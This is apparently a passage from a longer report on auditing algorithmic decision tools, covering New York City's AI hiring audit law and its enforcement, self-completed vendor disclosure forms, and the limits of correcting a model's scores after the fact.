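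Insurers could have their vendors audited in the same way. A regulator would collect a fee from every insurer, assign the auditors and repeat some of their work. Letting insurers choose the auditors would be a poor substitute, because an insurer that profits from refusals gains as much from a lenient audit as its vendor does. Medical decisions are harder to check than chimney emissions, because competent doctors can disagree about the same patient. But if those disagreements don't favour particular vendors, they add random error, which is less harmful than systematic error.

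### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial decision software. Employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion must hire an independent auditor every year, post the results on their websites and tell applicants about the tools. For each sex, race and ethnicity, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most frequently selected group.

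The law requires no particular result. An employer whose tool selects women half as often as men complies by publishing a ratio of 0.5, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The company under scrutiny chooses and pays the auditor, as in Gujarat before the experiment. The law also leaves much to the auditor's judgment. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules do not settle how auditors should get access to the algorithm, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it. The rules also allow an audit to leave out some historical data, such as particular periods, if it discloses the omission.

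Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore buy the same software, and only the one that says it gives the score more weight than any other criterion would need an audit.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers a few months after the law took effect. They searched as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

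The other employers did not necessarily break the law. They may not have used such a tool, or may have concluded that theirs fell outside the definition. Outsiders cannot tell compliance from violation, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using automated tools for jobs in the city but still used them elsewhere, so the law changed at least one employer's behaviour.

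Of 386 published impact ratios, only nine were below 0.8, the usual warning level in US employment cases. The number may be this low because employers published only favourable audits. In interviews for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, if not most, fell below 0.8. Several interviewees had clients that paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer in Wright and colleagues' pilot search took down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the main study began.

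An employer might save money by hiding such a report. The fine for withholding it is at most $1,500 a day for one violation, or $547,500 a year, while publishing a bad result, such as a ratio of 0.7, could provide evidence for a discrimination case that costs much more.

Even when done honestly, audits can miss problems. The rules allow an employer to use data pooled from several of a vendor's clients if the employer's own data are included. An audit of pymetrics' pooled data, for example, would have missed all 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants. Auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data. The published reports omitted a fifth of their ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups.

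### What happened when the state checked the city

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how New York City enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection agency had reviewed 32 companies that published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These involved matters such as audit quality and auditor independence.

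The 32 companies had at least published something, so they were unlikely to be the worst offenders. The agency relied mainly on complaints to find employers that had published nothing, but it received hardly any. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75 percent went to the wrong place. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Better call handling would only partly fix this, because applicants seldom know whether a tool rejected them or whether the law covers it.

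The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do much beyond answering complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. But it declined to investigate why there were so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the agency no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that proactive enforcement is allowed but rare.

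DLA Piper, a law firm, and Timko and Schmidt's consultancy tell employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. Both also sell compliance help, and their forecast is less certain because the agency refuses to look beyond complaints. The city has a similar problem with its own software. City & State (2026) reported in August on a separate state audit, which noted that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use.

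### Forms that vendors fill in themselves

A buyer can also ask the vendor directly. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 US public bodies, mainly state and local, publishes a form called the AI FactSheet. Its 23 open-ended questions cover topics such as a system's purpose, training data and performance. More than 300 public bodies use the form. The coalition's reviewers mainly check whether a form is complete, not whether the answers are true.

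In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (April 2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues analysed 39 forms completed by vendors and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. They scored the forms' disclosure on a three-point scale. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 forms getting the top score. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score, and one vendor wrote only that its data came from "proprietary methods".

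The answers on performance were no better. Twenty-one forms contained no results, although 18 of these mentioned a way of measuring performance. Others gave a figure, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", without saying how the vendor had tested the system. None of the reported tests used public data that would let a buyer repeat them.

One vendor answered a question about performance by citing a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". Buyers use figures like this to choose products. The figure may well be accurate, but it does not show how often the reports are wrong. The form was supposed to help buyers look beyond such figures, but vendors used it to advertise them, as several said in the interviews. The coalition posts many completed forms in a searchable public registry, and one vendor hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product.

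Some vendors had better reasons for saying little. Information they give to a public body can become a public record that competitors can read. Others had built their products on another company's language model and did not know what data had gone into it, which a legal duty to answer would not change. Not every buyer wanted technical detail, either. One city employee told the researchers that what mattered was how the system solved the problem.

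### Inputs, outputs and later outcomes

The FactSheet asks mostly about inputs, such as training data and design, while New York's audits look at outputs, the decisions a system makes. An audit can also examine outcomes, meaning what happened to people afterwards or whether the decisions were right. Each can find faults that the others miss:

| What the auditor examines | Example of a fault it can find | Example of what it can miss |
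|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A health score that predicts cost instead of illness | How many patients lose help as a result |
| Outputs | A hiring tool that selects one group less often | Good applicants of every group whom it rejects |
| Outcomes | Needed care that a reviewer refused | Patients whose doctors no longer ask for the care |

An input audit is the most direct way to find a rule like Fir's, which rejected anyone with a long employment gap. But it requires the vendor's cooperation, and employers and the auditors they hire rarely have access to the vendor's training data or its software's inner workings. Output audits need less cooperation, since the buyer usually has the decisions. A regulator could run the same stored requests through several vendors' systems and compare their refusals. This would show that Cedar refuses more than Ash, but not how many of Cedar's refusals are wrong.

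Finding that out requires someone to decide the cases again. Gujarat's back-checks are a good model for this. Suppose a regulator draws 60 refusals at random from each of the three hypothetical vendors, and clinicians review them without knowing what the vendor decided. If the clinicians judge correctly, 95 percent of such samples would give estimates within these ranges:

| Vendor | Refusals | Wrongful refusals | Range of estimates from 60 cases |
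|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 120 | 20 | 12–28 |
| Birch | 180 | 60 | 42–78 |
| Cedar | 240 | 130 | 104–156 |

The ranges do not overlap, so 180 reviews would usually be enough to rank the vendors. An insurer that deducted $1,000 for each wrongful refusal would then choose Birch if the estimates were close to the true numbers. If the clinicians recognised only half of the wrongful refusals, the insurer would still choose Cedar.

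The clinicians could undercount wrongful refusals for two reasons. They might defer to the vendor if they knew it had refused the request, so the regulator should mix in some approved requests and conceal the original decisions. They would also see only the records the doctor submitted, so if the vendor had made documents hard to send, the file would be incomplete and the refusal might look justified.

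Unlike appeals, random re-review includes patients who never complain. The typical back-check in Gujarat took place ten days after the audit, and re-reviewing refusals within that time could still get some of these patients treated.

Outcome audits are most practical in health insurance, because a clinician can still assess a treatment that the insurer refused, whereas lenders and employers seldom learn how the people they rejected would have done. Health insurers also have the most to gain from a harsh vendor.

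### Corrections without access to the model

An audit that finds a fault is of limited use if the buyer cannot fix it. *Fairness Theatre* tested what a buyer can do when it receives a vendor's scores but cannot change the model that produces them. The researchers used records of 168,550 students at an Ontario college that had bought software to predict who would finish their programme. Advisers offer help to students who the software predicts will not finish. The researchers could not experiment on the college's system, so they built a similar one and tried six published methods of correcting its results without changing the model.

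One method was supposed to make predictions equally reliable for women and men who went on to succeed. It almost closed the gap, raising the share of these students correctly predicted to succeed from 96.6 to 99.8 percent for women and from 93.1 to 99.5 percent for men. But it did so by predicting success for nearly everyone. Among students who did not succeed, the share wrongly predicted to succeed rose from 56 to 84 percent for women and from 41 to 73 percent for men. Students wrongly predicted to succeed would not have received a call from an adviser.

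Two other methods wrongly helped international students because the researchers had set them up to treat the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. The system already predicted success for 91.6 percent of international students, compared with 75.6 percent of domestic students, and one of the methods raised the figure for international students to 95.6 percent. Another method made the rates for different groups almost equal by marking about half of all students as at risk, far more than the advisers could contact.

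The exact error rates apply only to the researchers' copy, and a real vendor's system might respond differently. The general problem also affects New York's impact ratios. Suppose a hiring tool passes 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, a ratio of 0.75. If the employer lowers the passing score and the tool now passes 60 percent of men and 50 percent of women, the ratio rises to 0.83, above the usual warning level of 0.8, but the gap is still ten percentage points. The extra applicants go to recruiters, and the law does not require audits of recruiters' decisions.

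A vendor can correct a model better than a buyer can because the vendor can change what the model predicts. The developer of the cost-predicting health algorithm did this when it added illness to the target. A hospital that had only the scores could have adjusted the cut-off for each group, but it could not have made the scores measure illness. A contract that gives the buyer a right to audit should therefore also require the vendor to fix the problems the audit finds.

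### When a weak audit is better than none

Kuehnert and colleagues found that even an incomplete FactSheet can start a useful conversation, and they do not recommend abandoning the form. One vendor wrote that it dealt with bias through "a mandatory human review process", which gives the buyer reason to ask who does the reviewing and how often they overrule the software. A public employee described a vendor that answered imperfectly but openly because it did not expect the agency to use the answers against it. Such conversations depend on the buyer wanting to know more, and an insurer that is happy with its savings may not ask follow-up questions.

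Poor disclosures can also help outsiders. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations in New York because the companies had published audits for the staff to check. In the calculation, an audit that detects only half of the needed care that was refused still reduces the rise in H from $4.05 to $1.88.

But this benefit disappears if the weak audit replaces a better one. Suppose an insurer would otherwise have paid for an independent review of refusals, with a random error of 4 and no bias, and H would not have risen at all. If the insurer instead accepts a certificate that every vendor can get, H rises by the full $4.05. The certificate may also protect the insurer from blame, since the insurer can point to an audit if asked why it never looked into the refusals.

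Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to certify a system's quality based only on the vendor's answers. They suggest combining the forms with independent audits, trial runs and networks in which public buyers share their experience. Such networks would make it harder for a vendor to hide late delivery or broken software from its next client. They would be less useful for finding wrongful refusals, which the previous client may never have noticed.
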